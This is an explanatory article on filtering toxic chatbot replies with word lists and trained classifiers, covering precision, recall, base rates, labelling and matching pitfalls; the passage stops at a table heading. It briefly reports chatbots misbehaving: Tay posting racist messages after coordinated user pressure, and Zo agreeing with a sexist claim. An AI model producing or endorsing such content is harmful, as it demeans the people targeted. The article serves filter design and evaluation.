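# Word Lists and Trained Classifiers for Detecting Toxic Chatbot Replies

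## How an output filter works and how its errors are counted

An output filter is a program that checks a chatbot's candidate reply before the user sees it, then lets the reply through, blocks it or has it replaced. Operators use these filters against toxic replies, meaning replies that the operator's written rule forbids, such as those containing slurs, insults, threats or unrequested profanity. Some filters match the reply against a word list. Others use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be toxic. Both kinds of filter let some toxic replies through and block some harmless ones. Most practical choices about filters, such as which method to use, which words to list and how strict to be, depend on how many errors of one kind an operator will accept to avoid errors of the other.

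The usual cautionary case is Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24 that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, a coordinated group of users had it posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, according to the BBC's *Tay*, and Microsoft switched it off. Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), says the developers had built in "a lot of filtering" but had overlooked this particular attack.

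### Where the filter sits

In a running service, the filter sits between the model and the user. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one for other companies' chatbots, and *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the steps. The service first checks the user's message. If the message breaks a rule, the service discards the model's work and sends the user a prewritten notice. Otherwise, it checks the model's reply. If the reply breaks a rule, the service replaces it with another prewritten notice or, if the problem is sensitive information, masks that part. A reply that passes goes out unchanged. The customer still pays for generating a blocked reply.

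This order is awkward for chatbots that stream, meaning they display a reply while the model is still generating it. OpenAI's moderation guide tells developers to check the filter's results before showing a reply, but with streaming the scores arrive only when the full reply is finished. An operator who relies on those scores has to hold the text back until then or accept that some users will read a toxic reply before the filter has scored it.

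The same tools can also filter the text a chatbot learns from. In *Conversational AI*, their account of the first Alexa Prize (Amazon's 2017 competition for university-built chatbots), Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) wanted to filter both training data and replies. Dialogue data commonly came from internet forums and film subtitles, whose tone often did not suit a voice assistant, so it needed cleaning. Each candidate reply also needed a check before Alexa spoke it. One classifier can do both jobs. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI cleaned that model's training data partly with its Moderation API, which it also offers to developers for checking replies.

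Wrongly removing harmless text matters less in training data than in a chatbot's replies, because users notice a blocked answer but not a missing web page. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose developers scored web documents with a toxicity classifier and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language. Models trained on cleaned data still need an output filter, though. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that such models still produce toxic text in response to particular prompts, even if they may produce less of it unprompted. It also describes a 2020 comparison by Xu and colleagues of several remedies, some applied in training and some at reply time. The most successful was a classifier that checked both the user's and the model's messages and triggered a canned response whenever it flagged either.

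### Word lists and classifiers

A word-list filter searches the reply for each entry on the list and flags the reply if it finds any match, regardless of the rest of the sentence. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* documents a current example. The customer can turn on a ready-made profanity list, which AWS updates, and add up to 10,000 entries of up to three words each. The program looks for exact matches, and the customer decides whether a match blocks the reply or is only reported. A curated list is a short list of words that are nearly always offensive, while a broad list is longer and includes words with harmless uses.

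A classifier gives each reply a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the filter flags replies that score above a threshold set by the operator. Training fixes how the classifier scores replies, but the operator can quickly change the threshold without changing the model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of ways to make language models less toxic, compares word lists and classifiers as filters for training data. Its word filter removed every example that contained a word from a reference list, while its classifier filter removed every example that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify, a freely available toxicity classifier. Some products offer a few preset strengths instead of a numeric threshold. The system described in AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* sorts replies by confidence that they are harmful (none, low, medium or high) and lets the customer choose a filter strength.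 Low strength blocks only high-confidence cases, medium strength also blocks medium-confidence ones, and high strength blocks everything except "none".

### The confusion table

Suppose people label 1,000 chatbot replies and find 50 toxic. A filter then checks the same replies and flags 60, of which 40 are toxic.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Let through | 10 | 930 | 940 |
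| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion table. The usual error measures all come from its four inner cells.

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged replies that are toxic | 40 / 60 = 66.7% |
| Recall | share of toxic replies that the filter flags | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless replies that the filter flags | 20 / 950 = 2.1% |
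| Accuracy | share of all replies that the filter judges correctly | (40 + 930) / 1,000 = 97% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.667 × 0.8 / (0.667 + 0.8) = 0.73 |

Other names are in circulation. Recall also goes by sensitivity, true positive rate or detection rate, and precision by positive predictive value.

Precision and the false-positive rate give very different impressions of the same 20 mistakes. The false-positive rate is the 20 mistakes divided by all the harmless replies, and it is only 2.1% because there are so many harmless replies. Precision is the share of blocked replies that were actually toxic, so a precision of 67% means that about a third of the replies the filter blocked were harmless.

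Accuracy is an unreliable measure of a filter's usefulness. A filter that flags nothing gets the 950 harmless replies right and the 50 toxic ones wrong, so it is 95% accurate with a recall of zero. Its precision is undefined because it flags no replies. A working filter can even be less accurate than no filter. One that catches 40 of the 50 toxic replies and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones is 94% accurate, though many operators would happily install it.

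F1 avoids this problem because it doesn't count the harmless replies that the filter correctly let through. It is also a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. If 5% of replies are toxic, a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. Its F1 is about 0.10, while the ordinary average would be 0.525. The weakness of F1 is that it treats precision and recall as equally important, which an operator has no particular reason to do.

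### Moving the threshold

The figures above describe one filter at one setting. With a classifier, the operator can change the setting by moving the score threshold. The table below lists ten replies, four of them toxic, from highest score to lowest. The last two columns give precision and recall with the threshold just below each row, so that the filter flags that row and every row above it.

| Score | Label | Precision | Recall |
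|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | toxic | 100% | 25% |
| 0.91 | toxic | 100% | 50% |
| 0.83 | harmless | 67% | 50% |
| 0.74 | toxic | 75% | 75% |
| 0.62 | harmless | 60% | 75% |
| 0.55 | harmless | 50% | 75% |
| 0.41 | toxic | 57% | 100% |
| 0.30 | harmless | 50% | 100% |
| 0.18 | harmless | 44% | 100% |
| 0.05 | harmless | 40% | 100% |

With the threshold at 0.90, the filter flags two replies, both toxic, and misses the other two toxic ones. At 0.70 it flags four replies, three of them toxic. At 0.40 it catches all four toxic replies but also flags three harmless ones. As the threshold drops, recall rises from 50% to 75% to 100%, while precision falls from 100% to 75% to 57%.

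Each of these pairs is an operating point. Plotting them all, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, gives a precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, build the curve in much the same way as the table, by sorting the test examples by score and working through the list, so each point represents one threshold. The curve for a perfect classifier would reach the top right corner.

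The curve slopes downward overall, though not necessarily at every step. Recall never falls as the threshold drops, because the filter keeps everything it had already flagged. Precision can rise or fall, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out, and in the table it rises from 67% to 75% when the threshold drops past the toxic reply scored 0.74. At the left end, where the threshold is above the highest score, the filter flags nothing and precision is undefined. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the curve can start anywhere between 0 and 1. This one would have started at zero if the reply scored 0.96 had been harmless. At the right end, the filter flags everything, so precision equals the share of toxic replies in the set, here 40%. A classifier that scored replies at random would have about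 that precision at every threshold.

A word list produces no scores to sort, so it gives a single point on a precision-recall plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a curve requires a method that produces scores, not just a fixed division into two groups. An operator can add or delete words, but somebody has to choose them, and the result is a different list with a different point. Giving each word a weight and adding up the weights turns the list into a simple classifier. An operator can compare a list with a classifier by putting the list's point on the classifier's plot and finding the classifier's precision at the same recall. If the classifier's precision is higher, it is the better filter at that recall. Comparing their precision at different recalls is of little use.

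Published work often gives two or three operating points instead of a whole precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich show that joining these points with straight lines overstates the classifier's precision. For example, in a set of 2,020 items, 20 of them toxic, a strict threshold might catch 5 toxic items with 5 false flags (recall 25%, precision 50%), and a looser one might catch 10 with 30 false flags (recall 50%, precision 25%). At a recall of 40%, a straight line between these points gives a precision of 35%. But each extra toxic item caught adds five false flags, so at that recall the filter has 8 correct flags and 20 false ones, and its precision is 29%.

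Other publications summarize the curve as the area under it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports areas of 0.790 for hate and 0.832 for harassment, among other categories, for its moderation model. The area is useful for ranking models on one test set, but a developer cannot determine from it what precision to expect at a given threshold.

### How the base rate changes precision

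Precision also changes with the base rate, the share of all replies that are toxic before filtering, even when the filter stays the same. This misleads people more than the other factors that affect precision.

A filter with recall R and false-positive rate F checks n replies, and the base rate of toxic replies is b.

- Toxic replies number bn, and the filter flags a share R of them: bRn correct flags.
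- Harmless replies number (1 − b)n, and the filter flags a share F of them: (1 − b)Fn false flags.
- Precision is correct flags divided by all flags, and n cancels:

**precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)**

With b = 0.05, R = 0.8 and F = 20/950, the formula gives a precision of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or 66.7%, which matches the confusion table. If R and F stay fixed, the same filter's precision still changes with the share of toxic replies. It is 97% on a test set that is half toxic, but 16% where one reply in 200 is toxic, which means five of every six blocked replies are harmless. F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.27 over the same range.

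Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same relation with the ratio of positive to negative cases in place of b, and tests it on artificial data. He trained a simple classifier and drew its precision-recall curve on a test set with 5,000 cases of each kind. He then used the relation to predict the curve for a set with only 500 positives, and the prediction agreed well with the curve he measured. Accuracy can stay the same even when precision falls. In a small example from Saito and Rehmsmeier, recall is 60% and the false-positive rate is 40% on two sets of 20 items, one with 10 positives and one with 5. Accuracy is 60% on both sets, but precision is 60% on the first and 33% on the second.

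Many papers instead plot recall against the false-positive rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Neither quantity depends on the base rate, so the curve stays the same when the proportion of toxic replies changes. This helps when comparing results across test sets, but it can also make a poor filter look good. Davis and Goadrich construct two classifiers for a set of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The second has the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.875 to 0.813, but the first has the larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.514 to 0.038, because it ranks more than half of the positives at the very top, while the second ranks them among many false flags.

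A precision figure from a test set therefore says little about live use unless the base rates in both are known, and *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* warns that they often differ. It recommends collecting enough toxic and harmless examples to measure R and F well, then putting any base rate of interest into the formula, instead of trying to make the test set imitate live traffic. This assumes that R and F carry over to live replies, which they may not if the harmless replies in the test set were unusually easy or hard to classify. Measuring F well also takes many harmless examples. If one reply in 200 is toxic, recall is 80%, and the test set holds 500 harmless replies, the formula gives a precision of 67% when the filter wrongly flags one of those 500 and 40% when it wrongly flags three, so two doubtful labels could make a tolerable filter look bad.

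## Defining toxic replies and labelling a test set

The operator first writes down which replies the chatbot should not give, because doubtful labels often come from a vague rule. Labellers then apply the rule to a sample of the chatbot's replies to create the test set. A filter's precision and recall depend on the rule, so they can change if the operator rewrites it, even if the filter stays the same.

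### The written rule

Most builders start from a list of categories, and the lists are much alike. For the 2017 Alexa Prize, Ram and colleagues looked for five kinds of reply, which Dinan and colleagues list in their survey. Perspective API, a free classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, became the usual tool for measuring toxicity in research. Rieder and Skop (2021) report in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that Perspective's labellers marked five attributes besides toxicity. Hive, which sells moderation software, publishes its categories in its *Text Moderation* guide.

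| Kind of reply | Ram and colleagues | Perspective | Hive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | profane | profanity or obscenity | profanity |
| Sexual content | sexual | sexually explicit | sexual |
| Attacks on groups | racially inflammatory; other hate speech | identity-based attack | hate |
| Insults to a person | not listed | insulting | bullying |
| Violence | violent | threatening | violence |

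Categories with similar names can cover different text. Hive's scheme puts a neutral news report of a shooting under violence, at the mildest of three flagged levels. The same report has no obvious place in Perspective's scheme because it threatens nobody. Hive's levels are a good source of borderline cases for anyone drafting a rule. Saying "I will" do something violent is level 3, saying "I might" is level 2, and an obvious joke is level 1. A sentence that condemns a slur is level 2 if it repeats the word and level 1 if it doesn't. An operator whose chatbot helps with history essays would probably allow both kinds of sentence.

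Labelling the categories separately is better, because an operator can merge them later but would have to relabel the data to split them. The New York Times gave Jigsaw years of its moderators' tags as training data, and most of the rejected comments carried a single tag, "inflammatory". Bassey Etim, a former community editor there, told Rieder and Skop that the newspaper would probably have used finer tags if it had known what they were for.

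Whether the rule should cover profanity is a policy choice, because the same reply can be acceptable to one customer and not to another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes avoiding swearing a "guideline", the lowest of its five levels of instruction. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Amazon goes further with a "Sassy" style for its Alexa+ assistant, which offers "occasional censored profanity". The style launched in March 2026, according to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus just got an 'unfiltered' personality* (2026). Customers must pass extra security checks to turn it on, and it is unavailable when Amazon Kids is enabled.

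"No swearing unless the user swears first" is an unclear compromise. In August 2026, Graham Barlow described, in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, a chat about a television series in which ChatGPT used the f-word before he had, although he had written "God damn". Whether ChatGPT broke the rule depends on whether "God damn" counts as swearing, and two labellers could easily disagree.

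Whether a reply is acceptable can depend on the audience even when it contains no swearing. Dinan and colleagues mention a chatbot, Alana, that read out a newspaper article declaring Santa Claus "definitely dead", which is harmless unless a child is listening. A usable rule for a general assistant might forbid slurs, insults aimed at the user or at real people, threats, agreement with hateful statements, and profanity that the user has neither requested nor used. It would list exceptions, such as explaining what a slur means, translating an insult or writing dialogue for a villain, and give an allowed and a forbidden example for each distinction.

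### Perspective's definition and its labelling instructions

Even a short definition of toxicity can differ between the version users read and the version labellers read. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make people leave a discussion". The instructions to labellers, which Rieder and Skop reproduce, covered any comment that was rude or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the "or" makes either condition sufficient. They wrote their critique, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, as the service approached its closure at the end of 2026.

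The reply "That film was a load of crap" is rude, but few people would leave a conversation over it, so it is toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition. A developer who had read only the definition would count a flag on that reply as a false positive, even though the flag is consistent with the labels used to train the classifier.

The condition about leaving is itself unreliable. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, which suggests that toxic posts keep some readers engaged. The condition also suits a comment section better than a chatbot, whose user may leave because the answer was wrong or because they got what they came for. Labellers can apply a rule about what a reply contains more easily than they can predict what a reader will do.

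A classifier can look very poor when it is tested against a rule it did not learn. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which researchers compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Toxicity and incivility overlap, but changing the threshold on a toxicity score doesn't make it a measure of incivility.

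Much of Jigsaw's procedure is still worth copying. Workers first had to pass a test on comments with known answers, and the instructions included eight examples. At least ten people rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label. However, the workers saw each comment without the conversation around it, which a new test set should avoid.

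### Replies that are toxic only in context

Dinan and colleagues distinguish two ways a chatbot can offend. In what they call the instigator effect, the chatbot itself produces the offensive content, as Tay did. In the yea-sayer effect, the user says something hateful and the chatbot agrees with it. A reply such as "I agree with you!" is toxic after a racist statement, even though it would be pleasant after a remark about the weather.

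Their example of the yea-sayer effect comes from a 2019 test of Zo, another Microsoft chatbot. The tester wrote, "Women exaggerate problems they have at work." Zo answered, "Heck women:(". Few profanity lists would contain either word, and the reply means little without the message before it.

A filter that reads only the reply, whether it is a word list or a classifier, must either block "I agree with you!" even when the agreement is harmless or allow it even when the agreement is toxic. Perspective, for example, gave a text the same score whatever came before it. Cleaner training data does not solve the problem either. One chatbot that Dinan and colleagues cite still responded inappropriately to users' abuse after training on filtered data.

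The test set should store each reply with the messages that led to it, and labellers should record whether the reply is toxic on its own and whether it is toxic in context. Sometimes a reply that seems toxic on its own is acceptable in context, for instance when the user asked what a slur means. Comparing the two labels also shows the limits of a filter that reads only the reply. If 10 of 50 toxic replies are toxic only in context, such a filter can't get above 80% recall without also blocking harmless replies that use the same words.

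### How far labellers agree

A single column of labels understates how much people disagree about toxicity. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic, so labels depend partly on who assigns them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that one-size-fits-all classifiers such as Perspective fail to reflect this range of views.

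The survey covered toxicity in general in social media comments, not chatbot replies. Labellers should agree more often on profanity alone, since they mostly have to recognize words. Identifying insults requires them to judge tone and target, since "you're impossible" can be affectionate. Hate speech may be harder still, because some of it relies on stereotypes or coded terms that labellers must already know. An operator should therefore measure agreement for each category instead of using one overall figure.

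The plain percentage of replies on which two labellers agree is a poor measure when toxic replies are rare. If each labeller marks a random 5% of replies as toxic, they will agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Two labellers who each mark 5% of replies as toxic and agree on 97% of all replies have a kappa of 0.065 / 0.095, or 0.68. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

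Labelling errors limit even a perfect filter's score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are toxic under the rule, and the labellers miss 5 of them and wrongly mark 10 harmless ones. Then 98.5% of the labels are correct, and 55 replies are labelled toxic. A perfect filter flags the 50 toxic replies, but only 45 of them are labelled toxic. Its measured precision is 45/50, or 90%, its recall is 45/55, or 82%, and its F1 is 0.86. A filter that scored an F1 of 0.92 on this test set must have reproduced some of the labellers' mistakes.

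Adding labellers reduces errors caused by carelessness. If each one applies the rule correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time and the majority of five about 94%. But more labellers can't settle a disagreement about what the rule should be. If 60% of the public finds a joke offensive and 40% doesn't, asking more people only measures the split more exactly, and at least 40% will think the filter is wrong whatever it does. The operator has to decide such cases, add them to the rule as examples and have the affected replies labelled again. This holds whether the labellers are people or language models.

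### How many toxic replies to label

The number of labels depends on how precisely the operator wants to know the result. Suppose a filter's true recall is p, and the test set contains n toxic replies drawn at random. Measured recall will vary from one sample to another, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard deviations of p, so the margin of error is:

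**E = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

Solving for n gives:

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²**

p is unknown before the test, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 3 percentage points, n = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0009 = 1,067.1, which rounds up to 1,068. If the operator is confident that recall is about 80%, an n of 683 is enough. A margin of 5 points requires at most 385, and a margin of 1 point requires up to 9,604.

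The 1,068 is the number of replies needed to calculate each measure, not the size of the whole test set. Recall needs that many toxic replies, precision that many flagged replies, and the false-positive rate that many harmless ones. A margin of 3 points is far too wide for a false-positive rate of around 2%. Narrowing it to half a point takes 3,012 harmless replies, though these are easy to find.

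Toxic replies are rare. If one reply in 200 is toxic, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five, and each one the filter misses lowers measured recall by 20 percentage points. Finding 1,068 toxic replies this way would mean labelling about 213,600 replies.

### Sampling by score band

The way around this is to label more of the replies that are likely to be toxic and then correct for having done so:

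1. Take a large random batch of the chatbot's replies, recorded before any filtering, and score them with an existing classifier.
2. Divide the batch into bands by score.
3. Draw replies at random within each band, taking a larger share from the high bands, and have people label them without seeing the scores.
4. Give each labelled reply a weight equal to the number of replies in its band divided by the number labelled there.

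Here is an invented example with 100,000 replies.

| Score band | Replies | Labelled | Toxic found | Weight | Estimated toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 95,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 4,000 | 500 | 25 | 8 | 200 |
| Above 0.7 | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 326 | | 895 |

The labellers found 326 toxic replies among 2,000. A plain random sample of that size would have contained about 18. The estimated base rate is 895 in 100,000, or about 0.9%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 16%.

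The weights also change the recall of any filter tested on the set. Say a new filter catches 270 of the 300 toxic replies in the top band and 10 of the 25 in the middle, but misses the one at the bottom. A simple count gives a recall of 280/326, or 86%. With weights, the filter catches 270 × 2 + 10 × 8 = 620 of an estimated 895 toxic replies, or 69%. The simple count overstates recall because most of the labelled toxic replies came from the band where they were easiest to spot. Precision and the false-positive rate need the same weights.

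The classifier's scores can't replace the labels. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores against a set that was half toxic and half harmless. Even if a score of 0.9 meant exactly nine toxic texts for every harmless one in that set, where only one reply in 200 is toxic, about 4% of replies with that score would be toxic. Harmless replies would outnumber toxic ones by 199 to 1 overall, so the ratio at that score would be 9 toxic to 199 harmless.

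The lowest band is worth labelling, even though labellers read a thousand replies there to find one toxic one, because it holds the toxic replies that the scoring classifier missed. Leaving it out raises the measured recall of any filter that misses the same kinds of replies. Classifiers miss some toxic replies for mundane reasons. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long reply would not have affected the score.

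Most of the uncertainty also comes from the lowest band. Finding one toxic reply in 1,000 is statistically compatible with anything from about 2 to 530 toxic replies in the whole band of 95,000. If the new filter misses all of them, and the estimates for the other two bands are right, its recall could be anywhere from 47% to 77%. The formula for 1,068 doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it assumes that every toxic reply has the same weight. Labelling 5,000 replies in the lowest band instead of 1,000, and finding five toxic, would narrow the range to 61–75%.

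A mistaken label in the lowest band can also badly distort the estimated total. In the first version of the sample, marking one harmless reply in that band as toxic would add 95 toxic replies to the estimate, while the same mistake in the top band would add two. A second labeller should check every toxic label in the lowest band, which takes little time because there are so few.

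## Building a word list, and why it blocks too much or too little

The builder of a word list decides which words go on it and what counts as a match. The matching rule can matter as much as the words. If the only entry is "crap", a filter that matches only whole words misses "crappy", while one that also matches parts of words blocks a reply that mentions skyscrapers.

### From text to match

The program first normalises the reply by converting different ways of writing the same letters into a single form. Lower-casing turns "CRAP" and "Crap" into "crap". Many filters also replace accented letters and look-alike characters with plain ones. These conversions lose information. A capital letter is often the only sign that "Dick" is a name. Without its accent, the Spanish "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus), so a filter could block the Spanish for "Happy New Year".

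Next the program splits the reply into words at spaces and punctuation marks. If it split only at spaces, it would compare "crap" with "crap!" and find no match. But splitting at every punctuation mark turns the half-censored "c**p" into "c" and "p", which match nothing.

The program then compares the words with the list. An exact match requires the whole word to equal an entry. If the list contains "crap", "scrap" passes, but so does "crappy" unless the operator adds it. Exact matching would also block a Romanian carp recipe, because "crap" is Romanian for carp.

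Substring matching finds the letters anywhere, even inside longer words. The single entry "crap" then matches "crappy", "crapping" and coinages like "craptastic", but also harmless words like "scrapbook" and "skyscraper". These false matches are known as the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. The computer-safety forum RISKS Digest (1996) reported that when Doug Blackie tried to register with the internet service AOL, its program rejected the name of the town, where he lived. After discussions with AOL staff, he registered by entering "Sconthorpe" instead.

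Twitter had the same trouble in May 2020. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a Guardian report that an anti-pornography filter kept Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, off the list of trending topics. Misspellings such as #cummnings and #dominiccummigs appeared there instead. The filter was probably matching "cumming", which neither misspelling contains. Such errors are easier to spot when a filter replaces matches instead of blocking the text. For example, replacing "ass" with "butt" turns "classic" into "clbuttic".

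The usual fix is a list of exceptions, which works for Scunthorpe, but somebody has to think of each harmless word or wait for a complaint. Regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings, offer more control. According to Squire and Gazda's *FLOSS as a Source for Profanity and Insults*, a 2015 study of messages between open-source programmers, profanity blockers generally used them to match text against word lists. A pattern for words that begin with "crap" doesn't flag "scrap", but it does flag a reply about the history of toilets that mentions Thomas Crapper, the Victorian plumber. A pattern that lists the endings to match would avoid this, but it would take more work to write.

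Stemming strips the endings from words so that related forms match. The Porter stemmer, a standard set of rules for English, reduces "crapped" and "crapping" to "crap", but it does the same to "craps", the dice game. It turns "crappy" into "crappi", which matches nothing unless the operator has also listed "crappy".

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the number of letters one must insert, delete or change to turn one word into another. Allowing a distance of 1 from "crap" catches "craap", but also "crab", "trap", "wrap" and "cramp". In *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, Sood, Antin and Churchill found that a pilot run on online comments flagged "shirt" and the name "Mike". They then exempted every word in an English dictionary or a list of first names, and made the permitted distance depend on the word's length. Surnames can still be wrongly flagged. Krapp,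 from Samuel Beckett's *Krapp's Last Tape*, is two edits from "crap".

The table shows which words each method flags if "crap" is the only entry and there are no exemptions.

| Word in the reply | Should the filter flag it? | Exact | Substring | Begins with "crap" | Same stem | At most one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crap | yes | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| crappy | yes | – | flag | flag | – | – |
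| crapping | yes | – | flag | flag | flag | – |
| craap | yes | – | – | – | – | flag |
| scrap | no | – | flag | – | – | flag |
| craps | no | – | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Crapper | no | – | flag | flag | – | – |
| crab | no | – | – | – | – | flag |

Exact matching produces no false flags here but misses three of the four forms it should catch. An English word has only a handful of forms, so the operator can fix most of these misses by adding the missing forms to the list. That is less practical in languages such as Finnish, where a noun has dozens of forms, so stemming is probably worth its errors there.

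### Languages written without spaces

Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a filter can't use them to split a reply into words, and matching the characters directly brings back the Scunthorpe problem. *Rephrasing Profanity in Chinese Text* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 三小, slang for "what the hell", which also forms the first two characters of 三小時, "three hours". The character 幹 can be the f-word, but 幹活 is an ordinary expression for doing work.

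Their system used 29 sets of hand-written rules to find rude expressions and replace them with milder ones. One rule changes 三小 only when it follows a verb. Another leaves unchanged a list of ordinary words that contain rude characters. The rules handled 85.56% of 2,389 test sentences correctly. However, every sentence contained a keyword from one of the rules, so the figure doesn't cover profanity for which the rules had no keyword. Some rules had very few test sentences. The rule for 三小 had only two, and it handled both correctly.

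Proper names also caused errors in Chinese. The rule for one slang term meaning "awesome" was right only 56% of the time, largely because a Taiwanese hamburger restaurant has the term in its name. Recognising the restaurant's name would have raised the figure to 94%. Word-segmentation software, which estimates where Chinese words begin and end, would help with "three hours" but is likely to be less reliable on names and new slang.

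### The cost of each added word

Entries in a word list differ in precision, the share of their matches that are actually offensive. A careful builder starts with words that are nearly always offensive, and later additions tend to be offensive less often. Eventually the candidates are words such as "devil", which can be part of an insult but is far more likely to appear in "devil's advocate" or "the devil is in the detail".

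In this invented example, a chatbot gives 100,000 replies, 1,000 of them toxic, and the operator adds words to the list in three batches. Each row counts only replies that the earlier batches did not flag.

| Words added | Newly flagged | Of these, toxic | Precision of the batch | Precision of the whole list | Recall of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs and the strongest swear words | 200 | 190 | 95% | 95% | 19% |
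| Milder swear words, such as "crap" | 300 | 180 | 60% | 74% | 37% |
| Words such as "devil" | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 16% | 41% |

The last batch raises recall by four percentage points but increases the number of wrongly blocked replies from 130 to 2,090. For almost any chatbot, the extra recall would not justify the extra errors. The second batch is harder to judge because it nearly doubles recall, but two in five of the additional replies it flags are harmless. The whole list's precision of 74% doesn't show this, so an operator should look at the replies that only the new entries would flag.

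The operator won't have enough replies to measure precision well for most entries on a long list. Amazon researchers tested a list of about 800 words, and AWS allows 10,000 entries. If a word appears in three labelled replies, all toxic, its true precision could still be as low as about 29%. The operator then has to rely on judgement or search a much larger batch of recorded replies for that word.

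A word's precision also depends on what people use the chatbot for. According to a newsletter from the civil-liberties group ACLU (1995), AOL banned the word "breast" but backed down after breast cancer patients protested online for several days. On a medical or cooking assistant, almost every reply containing that word would be harmless. Squire and Gazda counted "crap" in 1,070 of 21,049 messages that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sent to its developers' mailing list. Profanity on that list was often aimed at code, so the precision of "crap" for a coding assistant depends on whether the operator's rule forbids insulting somebody's code.

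Listing a phrase instead of a word can raise precision, but it lowers recall. For example, "go to the devil" is almost always rude. AWS's list can't include it, though, because each entry is limited to three words.

### The precision of a hate-speech list

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started with the website Hatebase's list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They drew about 25,000 tweets containing these terms and had at least three people label each one. They told labellers to consider the context and warned them that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

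A majority of labellers judged only 5% of the tweets to be hate speech. They called 76% offensive but not hateful, and 16.6% neither. The list's precision was therefore 5% for a rule against hate speech, but would have been about 81% for a rule against any offensive language.

Some of the harmless tweets matched the list because it included words such as "charlie" and "bird", which people seldom use hatefully. Many of the merely offensive ones quoted rap lyrics, used sexist words that labellers did not count as hate speech, or used a term that some Black Americans use in everyday talk. A list like this can therefore also remove a minority's ordinary speech.

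If one has to use a list, Davidson and colleagues recommend a smaller, more precise one over a larger one with higher recall, and they published a shortened version of Hatebase's. The advice makes sense for a filter that blocks every match, but it matters less if a match only sends the reply to a second check. Their own classifier was in effect a second check, because every tweet it scored had already matched Hatebase's full list. Of the tweets it labelled hate speech, 44% were hate speech, far more than the 5% among all the tweets that matched the list. It found 61% of the hate speech in the set. Both of the classifier's figures may be too high, because they trained the final model on the whole set and then applied it to the same tweets.

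### How much profanity two public lists caught

Nobody can calculate the Hatebase list's recall from that study, because it contains no tweets the list would have missed. Sood and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2012 paper by choosing 6,500 comments at random from a social news site. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to decide whether each comment contained profanity, including disguised or misspelt profanity. At least three workers judged each comment. The researchers dropped comments with less than 66% agreement, which left 6,354, of which 9.4% were profane.

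The researchers tested two word lists. The first came from phorum.com, and forum hosts shared it with one another. The second came from noswearing.com and contained words, including slang, that the public had contributed. They also trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier that learned from the labelled comments which word stems and pairs of words tended to go with profanity.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
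|---|---|---|
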